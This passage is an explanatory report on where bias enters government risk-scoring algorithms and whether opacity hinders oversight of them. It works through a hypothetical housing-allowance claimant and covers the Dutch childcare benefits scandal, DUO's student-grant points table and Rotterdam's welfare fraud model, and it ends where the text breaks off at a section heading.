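# Sources of algorithmic bias and whether opacity impedes oversight of government AI systems

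## How government scoring systems work, and what bias and opacity mean

Tax offices receive far more returns than they can audit, and welfare offices pay claims that nobody has time to verify line by line. Many agencies therefore use algorithms to choose which cases to examine more closely. An algorithm here is a set of rules that a computer follows to turn information about a person or a case into a result, often a risk score, which is a number for how likely the case is to need investigation. Police forces use a related kind of system that compares a suspect's photograph with a database of faces and scores each face for similarity.

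In some of these systems, officials write a few simple rules, such as two points for a claimant who has moved house this year, and a computer adds up the points. Others use machine learning, in which a program searches records of past cases for patterns associated with a certain outcome, then looks for those patterns in new cases. Agencies have also begun sorting cases with language models, which are programs that produce text in response to written instructions.

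Algorithmic bias usually means a scoring system's systematic tendency to produce unfair results for some group of people. Statisticians also call a sample biased when it does not match the population it came from, without implying moral criticism. Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), in *Bias in the Machine?*, warns that a dataset can count as unbiased in this statistical sense and still carry common prejudices about a group. The law uses narrower terms. Protected characteristics are traits, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

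Attempts to sort bias by its source go back at least to 1996, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems". They described three kinds, summarised in *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025). Preexisting bias exists in society or in the designers' minds before the system is built. Technical bias comes from the technology itself, such as a screen too small to show all the options or a vague concept that a programmer has reduced to a formula. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, for instance when users' abilities differ from what the designers expected. Machine learning put many more steps between the designer and the result, and *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) identifies seven sources of harm along that sequence.

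### One claim, from the old files to the official's desk

A hypothetical claimant, Mrs Demir, applies to her city for a housing allowance. She came to the country as an adult and cleans offices for two employers, and her hours change every week. Everything on her form is correct. The city runs each new claim through a machine-learning model and sends those with high scores to investigators, who can ask for bank statements or visit the claimant at home.

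Any trouble Mrs Demir has with the model begins years before she applies, when the city decides what the model should predict. The city wants to find fraud, but its database doesn't record fraud itself, just how past investigations ended. Somebody has to choose one of those recorded outcomes as the label, which is what the model learns to predict. "Fraud proven" is close to what the city wants, but there may be only a few dozen such cases, too few to train a model on. "Overpayment found" gives thousands of cases, but most of them are honest mistakes. The city often overpays people with irregular wages because it has to estimate their income in advance. A model trained to predict overpayments will therefore pick out people like Mrs Demir, and it may do so very accurately.

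*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius's 2018 study for the Council of Europe, gives a similar example from hiring. An employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late will mark down people who can only afford to live far from the office, however well they work. Suresh and Guttag call the general problem measurement bias, which occurs when a label or input is a poor stand-in for what people care about, or a worse one for some groups than for others. Their main example is using arrests to measure crime when police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely than others.

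Next the city gathers its past cases, but it has results only for claims that somebody chose to investigate. Suppose tip-offs and hunches led inspectors mostly to immigrant neighbourhoods. The files then contain many immigrants, and a model that tracks where wrongful claims were found will flag the same neighbourhoods. Having too few files on a group also causes harm, because the model has little data for assessing applicants from that group. Suresh and Guttag call this representation bias. They use the term historical bias when the files are complete and accurate but the world they describe is unjust.

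*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) uses a standard economic model of discrimination to show that biased inspectors can produce a scoring model that favors the group they are biased against. In the city's case, suppose inspectors open a file on a native-born claimant only when the signs are strong, and find something wrong in six files out of ten. They open files on immigrants on much weaker signs, and find something wrong in only three out of ten. A model that predicts how an investigation will end would then give immigrants lower scores, and the more prejudiced the inspectors were, the lower those scores would be.

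That argument holds only if the label records what was actually wrong with the claim. If the label is the inspector's opinion, the program will learn any prejudice the inspector has. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a British medical school in the 1980s. The school trained a program to sort applications, using its earlier admission decisions as the training data. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background, just as the earlier selectors had.

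The city must also choose the inputs. It leaves out ethnicity and nationality, and gives the model the postcode, the number of employers and the number of recent changes of address. In a city where ethnic groups live apart, the postcode provides much of the information that ethnicity would have provided. An input that tracks a protected characteristic without being one is called a proxy. Proxies are hard to remove because many also carry useful information. The number of employers, for example, may track foreign birth and may also predict overpayments. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on work by the researchers Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, notes that removing such inputs tends to make the predictions worse for everybody.

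Proxies can arise without machine learning. Stinson describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020 and then ran short of teachers. Pupils at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks for lessons, and the overwhelming majority of those with surnames beginning with Z were Chinese-Canadian. In United States census data, 6.8 per cent of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people. Stinson also supervised a university exam in a hall where nearly every student had a surname beginning with Z and nearly all were Asian. This disadvantaged no one, because every hall had the same desks and lighting. Alphabetical order became discriminatory in Toronto because the boards used it to allocate scarce teachers.

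During training, the program then adjusts the weight on each input until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, on average, across all the files. If nine files in ten concern people with one steady job, the average depends mostly on them. A sudden swing in monthly income may be a real warning sign in that group and mean nothing for a cleaner with two employers. Suresh and Guttag use the term aggregation bias for cases where one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. In their scheme, learning bias comes from the choice of what the program optimises. They cite experiments in which making a model more compact, or training it in a way that protects privacy, reduced performance most on the kinds of data that were already rare.

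Before the launch, the city tests the model on files held back from training. The model gets 85 per cent of them right, and the head of department signs it off. That figure can hide a much higher error rate for a small group. A model that misjudges 40 per cent of a group making up a tenth of claimants, and 12 per cent of everyone else, is still right about 85 per cent of the time. This is evaluation bias, and the best-known example concerns programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4 per cent and 4.4 per cent of two common test collections, so a program could do badly on them and still score well overall. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs on each group separately in 2018, they found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

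Mrs Demir's claim gets a score of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The city flags claims that score above a threshold, which a manager set at 0.60 because the investigators can handle about two hundred cases a month. If the threshold were 0.70, she would have received her allowance without learning that the model existed. A lower threshold catches more wrongful claims but also flags more innocent people, and the additional innocent people may come disproportionately from some groups.

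Her claim now reaches an official, whose screen shows the words "high risk". In principle, this official provides human review by checking the algorithm's output before anyone acts on it. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives several reasons to doubt that this check is effective. People tend to trust a computer's advice, which psychologists call automation bias. The official may lack the time or background to form a separate view, and following the screen is also safer for the official if something later goes wrong. Suresh and Guttag classify this as deployment bias, the gap between the job a model was designed for and the way people actually use it. Their example is a set of American risk tools that predict whether a defendant will offend again, which courts have also used to help decide the length of sentences.

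The investigator checks Mrs Demir's bank statements and finds an extra shift that she worked after sending in her form. Her file, marked "overpayment found, €40", goes into the data for next year's model. A neighbour who worked the same extra shift but scored 0.55 has no file. The new data therefore contain a little more evidence against people like Mrs Demir and none about the neighbour. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that police statistics can create the same kind of loop, because officers register more crime where they patrol more, and the figures then lead to still more patrols there. A city can weaken the loop by also investigating a random sample of claims, though that takes staff time and means investigating people nobody suspects.

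### Bias in the model and bias from human choices

Researchers have argued, sometimes bitterly, over how much of this bias to blame on the model. In June 2020, people shared an image in which a program had sharpened a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that such systems are biased when their data is biased, and that the same program trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, rejected the idea that a model only reflects its data, arguing that some designs do more harm than others and that changing the design can be less burdensome than collecting complete data on everyone.

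There is now some mathematics behind that position. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, asked how much of the difference in accuracy between two groups comes from the model. Write R_A(f) for the average squared error of a model f on group A, and R_B(f) for its error on group B. Train one model on each group's data alone, and call them f_A and f_B. The gap between them shows how much harder one group is to predict than the other:

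expected gap = | R_B(f_B) − R_A(f_A) |

Now train a single model f on the data of both groups together, and measure the gap again:

observed gap = | R_B(f) − R_A(f) |

If the observed gap is larger than the expected gap, the shared model has amplified the difference. Subramonian and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the two groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations. Stopping training early or tuning the penalty that keeps the model's weights small sometimes reduced the effect, but some gaps remained no matter how large the model was. They used simple linear models on artificial data and coloured handwritten digits. Their results show that a model can add bias of its own, but don't measure how much a welfare model adds in practice.

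"Bias in the model" can therefore refer to three of the sources, aggregation, learning and evaluation, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) groups under the term "algorithmic bias". Learning bias was added later. It was not among the six sources in the scheme that Suresh and Guttag first published in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019).

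A fix for bias works only if it targets the step where the bias enters. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a story about two colleagues at a hospital. One is building a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses too many in women. She adds more records of women, and the model improves. The other is building a model to rate job applicants and finds that it marks women down. He also adds more records of women, but the model doesn't improve, because its labels are ratings by human assessors, and more ratings from the same assessors contain the same prejudice.

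Stinson treats where a bias is located and who is responsible for it as separate questions. Even the kind of bias can be hard to identify. An app called Street Bump used drivers' phones to report potholes to the city of Boston, and because richer districts had more smartphones, it risked steering repairs towards them. This bias could be classed as preexisting, technical or emergent about equally well. Stinson takes this as a sign that Friedman and Nissenbaum's three categories are too coarse for today's debates. Even knowing that the fault lay in the data would not settle whether anyone should have foreseen it.

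Similarly, the model in Mrs Demir's city may be less accurate for cleaners than for clerks without anyone having wanted that. Still, people chose the files, used one model for everybody and tested it with a single overall figure, and a head of department accepted the result. For reasons like these, Arriagada-Bruneau concludes that bias is never a discrete defect that engineers can remove permanently, and that institutions should manage it as an ongoing condition. That seems right about responsibility, but people still need to find the faulty step, as in the hospital case.

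### Counting the people wrongly flagged

A false positive is a person whom the system flags or matches wrongly. There are several ways to count false positives, and a system that looks fair by one count can look unfair by another. The invented figures below cover two groups of 1,000 claimants each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claim, flagged | 50 | 150 |
| Correct claim, flagged (false positive) | 50 | 150 |
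| Wrongful claim, not flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Correct claim, not flagged | 850 | 650 |
| False positive rate | 50 / 900 = 5.6% | 150 / 800 = 18.8% |
| False discovery rate | 50 / 100 = 50% | 150 / 300 = 50% |
| False positive share | 50 / 1,000 = 5% | 150 / 1,000 = 15% |

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the formulas for the three measures. Each starts with the number of people the system wrongly flagged. The false positive rate divides that number by everyone who did nothing wrong, the false discovery rate divides it by everyone the system flagged, and the false positive share divides it by everyone in the group.

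This system treats both groups alike as measured by the false discovery rate, because half of the flags in each group are mistaken. An investigator can therefore give a flag the same weight whichever group the claimant belongs to. But an honest claimant in group B is more than three times as likely to be flagged as one in group A. This is partly because the groups have different base rates. The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome the model looks for, and it is 10 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B.

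American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict reoffending. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, ProPublica journalists found in 2016 that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind the program denied that it was unfair, and the two sides disagreed mainly over which standard of fairness to apply. Statisticians have since shown that an imperfect score cannot meet both standards when base rates differ between groups. Amsterdam's officials faced the same conflict when they tried to build a fair welfare model.

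The measures also require different data, and an agency may well publish the one that is easiest to produce. An agency that investigates every flagged claim can calculate the false discovery rate from its own case files. To calculate the false positive share, it also needs only the size of each group. The false positive rate requires the number of honest people in the group, including those who were never investigated, so the agency must check some unflagged claims too.

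All three also depend on the label. If inspectors judged group B more harshly, some of its 150 "wrongful" claims were correct, and the real situation is worse than the table suggests. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that officials without algorithms also discriminate, so it matters whether one compares a system with real officials or ideal ones.

### Opacity, and who is in the dark

A system is opaque when outsiders or officials cannot see how it works. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons for this: the owner keeps the system secret from others, people without the expertise cannot understand it, or it is too complex for even experts to follow.

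Agencies keep scoring systems secret from the public, usually on the grounds that claimants who knew the rules would get round them. A regulator with legal powers can often still demand the code. But a caseworker may know no more than Mrs Demir about how a score was reached, if the supplier treats the model as a trade secret or managers decide that caseworkers should see the score without the reasons.

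Publishing a model does little to help people who lack the expertise to understand it. Mrs Demir could download the model's code and understand it no better than before. A regulator that employs lawyers but no statisticians would not do much better, and an official who has both the manual and the score may have no idea why the model produced that score.

Complexity can make a system opaque even to its developers. A model with very many interacting weights may give a score that nobody can trace back to reasons. Governments face this problem to very different degrees. A list of points that officials wrote by hand has no such complexity, and a patient person can work through a model with a dozen inputs.

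All three concern how a system works, but people can learn a good deal about a system from its results alone. The measures in the table can be calculated without seeing the code. They do require counts of outcomes for each group, and an agency that keeps no record of ethnicity cannot count outcomes by ethnicity directly. In one experiment that Zuiderveen Borgesius describes, researchers created simulated internet users who differed only in the sex they declared, and found that Google showed the men more advertisements for coaching towards highly paid jobs. The researchers could detect this disparity from outside the system, but they could not tell whether Google, the advertisers or the other users had caused it.

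Bias can also go unmeasured when people have full access to a system. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk model for bias. An audit is a structured test of a system against stated criteria. CNAF had the model and the case files, so secrecy does not explain anything its officials did not know about bias in the model.

### Error, misuse and bias

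A scoring system can go wrong without being biased, and the kind of failure affects who is likely to notice it. If a clerk enters one of Mrs Demir's wages twice and her score jumps, that is an error. She can show her payslips, and anyone who reads the file afterwards can see what happened. Every system makes errors, and if they fall evenly on everyone, there may be no bias.

Suppose instead that a caseworker stops her allowance because of the score, when the city's rules require an investigation first. This is misuse, even if the model is working exactly as its designers intended. The evidence for it is in logs and staff instructions, or in differences between what the manual prescribes and what people do.

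An individual file shows almost no sign of bias. Mrs Demir's file shows a claimant with a high score and a small overpayment, as do many others. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of files by group. The failures can also make each other worse. For example, when a caseworker treats every flag as proof, a modest difference in flagging becomes a large difference in stopped payments.

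Sometimes the people affected can compare outcomes themselves. In 2020 the United Kingdom used an algorithm to assign school-leaving grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. Stinson reports that pupils at state schools tended to get lower grades than their teachers had given them, while pupils at private schools were more likely to have their grades raised. Days of protest followed. Pupils probably found the pattern easier to see because they could compare their official grades with their teachers' grades and with their friends' results. Benefit claimants cannot make these comparisons. Mrs Demir does not know her score, or that her neighbour's claim went through.

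Many writers hold that opacity is a large part of why algorithmic bias persists. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) gives it "a central role in the persistence of algorithmic bias", on the ground that a lack of transparency undermines accountability. Zuiderveen Borgesius makes the more modest claim that opaque decisions make it hard for people to judge whether they have suffered discrimination. That is difficult to dispute, but the stronger claim can be tested against the record of real government systems. If it is right, systems with public rules should show less bias than secret ones, or lose it sooner, and officials who learn of a bias should act on it.

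Testing the stronger claim means establishing, for each system, where the bias or error entered, who could have seen it, and what brought it to light. Evidence against the claim would include a public rule that disadvantaged a group for years, or an agency that measured the bias in its own system and kept using the system.

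## Dutch childcare benefits and student grants

The Dutch tax authority and student finance agency, DUO, both used risk scores to look for people receiving public money they were not entitled to. The tax authority's model was secret and was trained on past cases. DUO used a points table drawn up by officials, and the three criteria it used to score students had been public since 2012. Both agencies treated people with a migration background more harshly than others, and the government has apologised in both cases.

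### The childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and claims it back if the parent was not entitled to it. In the 2010s the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments, sometimes of tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e), cites it as a well-known case of discrimination, because the authority's campaign against fraud hit parents of non-Dutch origin harder than parents of Dutch origin.

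From 2013 the tax authority ran applications through a self-learning risk model trained on past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect. The model used Dutch nationality directly as an indicator, whereas Mrs Demir's imaginary city excluded nationality but used proxies for it. An official reviewed each of the highest-scoring applications and had to look for a fault without knowing why the score was high.

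The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which enforces privacy law, concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and two other uses of nationality data. In a 2021 report, Amnesty International called the practice racial profiling and warned that the model could reinforce its own bias through a feedback loop.

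Accounts differ on how much of the harm came from the model. Amnesty treated it as one of the main causes. The parliamentary committee that examined the affair in 2020 concentrated on the law and on how officials and judges applied it. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs lost the entire allowance, even if the gap was a few hundred euros, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also picked targets by hand. A special team investigated childminding agencies suspected of organising fraud, and stopped payments to the parents who used them. In the best-known case, at an agency in Eindhoven, the team stopped payments to about 300 families, whom it suspected because of their childminder rather than a risk score.

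The model could send an application to an official for review, but it did not affect how much a parent then had to repay. Under a milder law, the same scores would still have led to many unfair checks, but far fewer families would have been ruined. The law was therefore probably the larger cause of the damage, while the model and the manual selection helped determine who suffered it. Secrecy kept parents from learning that their nationality counted against them, but it doesn't explain the conduct of the staff who chose the indicators, since they knew nationality was among them.

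### A rule that fits on a page

Students in the Netherlands get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* put the difference in 2023 at €165 a month for students in higher education, so a student who pretended to have moved out could gain almost €2,000 a year. To catch such students, DUO gave everyone who received the larger grant a risk score. It scored more than 350,000 people between 2012 and 2023, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* by Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues.

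The formula needs only a multiplication and an addition:

risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + correction)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points for distance and age ranged from 120 for a student aged 18 or younger in the same postcode as their parents to 5 for a student over 24 who lived more than 50 kilometres from them. The correction added a maximum of 30 points for certain discrepancies between the ages in DUO's records and the municipal register. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

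In the full table that Holstege and colleagues reproduce, a 21-year-old student who lives three kilometres from home gets 65 points. Type of education alone changes that score to 78, which is high risk, for a student in the lowest vocational levels, and to 52, which is medium risk, for a student at university.

*Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024), by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias, traces the rule to a pilot in the Twente region and workshops in 2010. Investigators had seen families register their children at each other's addresses, and staff chose the criteria from experience and what they called common sense. They then set the weights using data on 934 students. Nobody documented how DUO had put together the comparison group, so if earlier investigators had concentrated on certain groups, the weights may reflect that focus.

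Following written work instructions, a DUO employee went down a list of students in each region, highest scores first, and chose whom to check. An outside firm then visited the address or questioned the neighbours. If DUO concluded from the firm's report that the student did not live there, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

### Lawyers and journalists find a pattern

In June 2023 the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative platform Investico and the broadcaster NOS published a survey of lawyers who had defended students against DUO. Of the 70 lawyers they approached, 32 shared information about 376 court cases. According to the lawyers, the student had a migration background in 367 of those cases. DUO was losing one case in four.

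This was weak statistical evidence because it covered only students who had gone to court and whose lawyers chose to answer. Still, it is hard to attribute a figure of 98 per cent to those limits alone. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO had to stop using the risk model straight after the news broke. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reported that DUO was to switch to random checks.

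Two investigations followed, one by the consultancy PwC for the ministry and one by Algorithm Audit for DUO. Neither had data on individual students' origins. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) relied on migration statistics by postcode, a method that Algorithm Audit considered too unreliable to use. The ministry nevertheless acknowledged that DUO had been more likely to visit students with surnames that did not sound Dutch, as Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* reported. On 1 March 2024 Dijkgraaf apologised for indirect discrimination.

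### Counting students by origin

Two months later, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, provided better figures. DUO sent the office records of who had received the grant, each student's risk category, which students staff had selected for checks, and the results. The office linked these records to the countries where the students and their parents were born. It returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, for 1,401 groups of students, so no one at DUO or Algorithm Audit learned any individual's origin.

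Algorithm Audit could now compare the groups' shares at each step of the process. The totals covered every recipient on the chosen dates in 2014 and 2019, so there was no sampling error. A student counted as having a non-European migration background if the student or a parent was born outside Europe. Grandchildren of migrants counted as Dutch because the office does not track them separately, so any bias against them cannot be seen in these figures.

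The totals also show why the three criteria worked as proxies. In 2014 students with a non-European background made up 22 per cent of all recipients, but 63 per cent of those in the lowest vocational levels and 13 per cent of those at university. They made up about 42 per cent of students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11 per cent of those living more than 50 kilometres away. They were also older on average, and the rule gave older students fewer points, so the age criterion partly offset the effect of the other two.

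Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives the figures for each step. The 2019 share for all recipients follows from its other totals.

| Share with a non-European migration background | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients of the grant | 22.0% | about 39% |
| Students rated high risk | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Students selected for a home visit | 63.2% | 69.1% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 45.5% | 59.1% |
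| Visited, misuse found | 86.3% | 75.8% |

In 2014 the rule rated students with a non-European background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Human review made the bias considerably worse, with staff selecting them for a visit 6.2 times as often. Even among students the rule had rated high risk, staff picked those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often.

In 2019, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating (0.9 times the rate). This was partly because DUO often did not know where the parents of recent migrants lived, and the rule produced no score without the distance to the parents' home. A check of the rule's overall output that year would have found almost nothing wrong, but staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

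The work instructions probably explain much of the manual bias. Staff were instructed to look for students living near their parents or with relatives, so distance counted twice, in the score and in the manual selection. The instructions also excluded student houses from visits, and students with a migration background were less likely to live in one. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials, but its remit did not cover how the manual bias arose, and staff could see each student's name on the lists.

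The results of the visits are harder to interpret because the group that seems unfairly treated depends on the measure used. The 2014 totals imply that about 40 per cent of visits to students with a non-European background found no misuse, against about 83 per cent of visits to other students. By this measure, the false discovery rate, the selection looks unfair to the other students. However, 1.3 per cent of students with a non-European background had a visit that found no misuse, three times the share among students of Dutch origin, so the selection looks unfair to students with a non-European background by the false positive share.

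Algorithm Audit attributes the many findings of misuse in this group largely to excessive checking. That explains why DUO found so many cases, but not why each visit was more likely to find misuse. Misuse may have been more common among the students selected, or DUO may have accepted weaker evidence against them. Objections succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin, which is some evidence against the second explanation, but DUO itself decided the objections. Random checks could have settled the question, but DUO's random samples from 2014 and 2017 together contained only about 25 cases of misuse, which was too few.

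### When a proxy becomes discrimination

None of this makes the rule unlawful by itself, because European law accepts such a disadvantage where a rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Holstege and colleagues cite a Spanish pension rule that failed this test. It treated part-time workers differently and never mentioned sex, but more than 80 per cent of Spain's part-time workers were women, and the EU's Court of Justice found indirect discrimination.

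Preventing grant fraud is a legitimate aim, so the argument was about the means. Algorithm Audit used DUO's random samples to test whether the criteria predicted misuse. Age did not predict it. Type of education did in 2014 but not in 2017, and distance did in both years, though only for some of the bands in DUO's table. In an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the government conceded that type of education had not been a justified criterion. It added that the equal treatment act does not protect people on that ground, so a vocational student of Dutch origin who had been disadvantaged by that criterion had no claim under the act.

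Distance was easier to defend because it had some predictive value. Computable reported that the Data Protection Authority nevertheless found no objective justification for the criteria and concluded that DUO had processed the students' data unlawfully. Others thought "indirect discrimination" was too mild a description. One member of the Tweede Kamer called it institutional discrimination, and Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) concluded that DUO had discriminated on grounds of both race and socio-economic status.

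### Searching for a disadvantaged group without ethnicity data

Few organisations can ask a national statistics office for help. Privacy law restricts the recording of ethnicity, and an exception for detecting bias in the EU's AI Act is still legally uncertain. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested a tool that looks for badly treated groups without knowing anyone's origin. It works by clustering, which means sorting people into groups with similar characteristics. Applied to the 2014 data, it went through these steps:

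1. The researchers removed the 34,050 students without a score, which left 214,599. For each one the tool received the type of education, age band and distance band, and whether the rule had rated the student high risk.
2. They set aside a fifth of the students for testing.
3. The tool put all the remaining students in one group and split it in two, placing together students who shared most of their characteristics.
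4. It then chose the group in which the ratings varied most and split that one. If p is the share rated high risk, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the group is high risk.
5. It repeated this until any further split would have made a group too small.
6. The researchers assigned the students they had set aside to the nearest group, and tested whether the high-risk share inside each group differed from the share outside it.

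The separate test data matter because the tool searches for differences. In a large enough dataset it will find some by chance, and a test on the same data would confirm them. Holstege and colleagues showed this in simulations with artificial data that contained no bias. They also required stronger statistical evidence because they were testing several groups at once.

The tool found three groups. The first consisted entirely of university students, mostly living far from home, and the rule had rated 3 per cent of them high risk. The figure was 19 per cent in the second group, mainly students in higher professional education, and 50 per cent in the third, mostly vocational students who lived close to their parents. Using the figures from Statistics Netherlands, the researchers estimated that 10, 17 and 41 per cent of students in the three groups, respectively, had a non-European background.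 An earlier run by Algorithm Audit, with a different minimum group size, produced somewhat different group boundaries but the same broad pattern.

The tool used only the three characteristics that the rule used, so anyone could already see from DUO's table that vocational students living near home got high scores. The connection with migration background came entirely from the official statistics. The test also covered only the ratings, not the manual selection, where most of the bias arose. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts, who would still have to ask who these students are and whether there is a good reason to treat them differently. The tool should be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody can see at a glance who will score high.

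### Why nobody noticed for over ten years

Secrecy is a poor explanation for the delay, because members of parliament, judges, lawyers and journalists could have read the criteria in letters to parliament from 2012 and in court rulings from 2013 and 2014. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that any outside party had warned DUO about bias before 2023. That finding is open to dispute, because the magazine De Groene Amsterdammer, which helped publish the 2023 investigation, reported that DUO had ignored warnings about discrimination, which would mean that some people had noticed the problem.

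The criteria were easy to read, but a reader could not tell from them who met them. Seeing the problem required knowing that most students in the lowest vocational levels who claimed the grant had a non-European background. DUO did not have this figure because it did not record ethnicity, but it could have asked Statistics Netherlands for it sooner than it did.

Nobody measured how DUO's selection affected different groups, and DUO had little reason to, because the system was a success by DUO's own measure. DUO produced annual reports on effectiveness, underwent privacy audits and drew random samples in 2010, 2014 and 2017, mainly to see how much misuse it was catching. Fewer than 4 per cent of the students in the last two samples were misusing the grant, compared with roughly 40 per cent of those DUO had selected.

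The childcare scandal prompted DUO to look for discrimination in 2019. It checked whether the rule used a protected characteristic directly, found that it didn't, and apparently went no further. That check would have flagged the tax authority's model, which had nationality as an input, but it could not detect a proxy for a protected characteristic. Much of the Dutch system for checking algorithms is also recent. The Netherlands Court of Audit's framework for examining them dates from 2021 and the national algorithm register from 2022, but the ban on indirect discrimination is decades older than DUO's rule.

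Algorithm Audit could not establish exactly how employees chose students from the lists, because the employees followed no single protocol. Unlike the points table, which could be inspected, this manual selection was opaque, and it skewed the checks more than the table did.

### Compensation and policy since 2024

On 29 October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a control process that indirectly discriminated. Two weeks later the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, according to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. In a letter on the next steps, which DUO published, the minister proposed to reverse DUO's decisions without distinguishing students who had abused the grant from those who had not. The minister acknowledged that some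 people who had deliberately abused the grant would also get money, and called this undesirable, but did not want the government to take the alternative of making students go to court for their rights.

The government has not settled whether agencies should profile people at all. Amnesty's 2024 report described plans to reintroduce risk profiling for the student grant. In June 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism recommended that public bodies stop using data-driven profiling in their tasks and services. Cursor's *State Commission* reported that the commission objected to filtering citizens by postcode, education level or income, and cited DUO as an example. The obvious replacement is random selection, which treats every student alike. On DUO's figures, however, inspectors would have to make about ten times as many visits to find the same number of cases, and nearly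 all of those visits would be to students who had done nothing wrong.

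## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and cannot regularly check them all. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine-learning model to help choose whom to investigate. The model had 315 inputs, compared with three criteria in DUO's points table. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. Alongside the model, the city continued to run random checks and themed checks of one group at a time, such as all the men in a postcode area.

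### From a case file to a risk score

Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes a model made up of 500 decision trees. Each tree contained up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and the answers led to a number. During training, the program added the trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To score a person, the model combined the 500 numbers and scaled the result to a risk score between 0 and 1. Because later questions in a tree depended on earlier answers, the same trait could raise one person's score and lower another's.

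The city ranked all recipients by score and treated the top tenth, about 3,000 people, as high risk, though it typically investigated only 1,000 to 1,500 a year. Some of those investigated only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others received a home visit. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes investigators going through a mother's laundry and counting the toothbrushes. An official review later upheld her complaint.

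The city disputes that these were fraud investigations. The mayor and aldermen described them to the city council as periodic interviews that mostly reveal mistakes, in *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023). However, the project was named "analytics uitkeringsfraude", or benefit fraud analytics.

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label had the same ambiguity, because it included honest mistakes. Recipients must immediately report even small changes in their finances or living situation, and the city acknowledges that many violations stem from this rule. People who read Dutch poorly are presumably more likely to break it by mistake, so the label could count against them as "overpayment found" did against Mrs Demir.

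About half the people in the training data had the "fraud" label, but when the city investigated a random sample of recipients, it found violations in only about 21 per cent. The training data mixed random checks with tip-offs and themed checks, so a group could look riskier just because the city had picked people in that group by a method that finds more violations. The city declined to explain in detail how it had selected the people in the data. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880.

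Fifty-four of the inputs came from caseworkers' opinions, such as how well a person could persuade others. The program also converted each free-text comment field to a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if it was blank, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model would use their notes. Another input was a numerical code for the person's language. Half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city told the journalists it did not know what 0 meant.

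### Code, model file and training data

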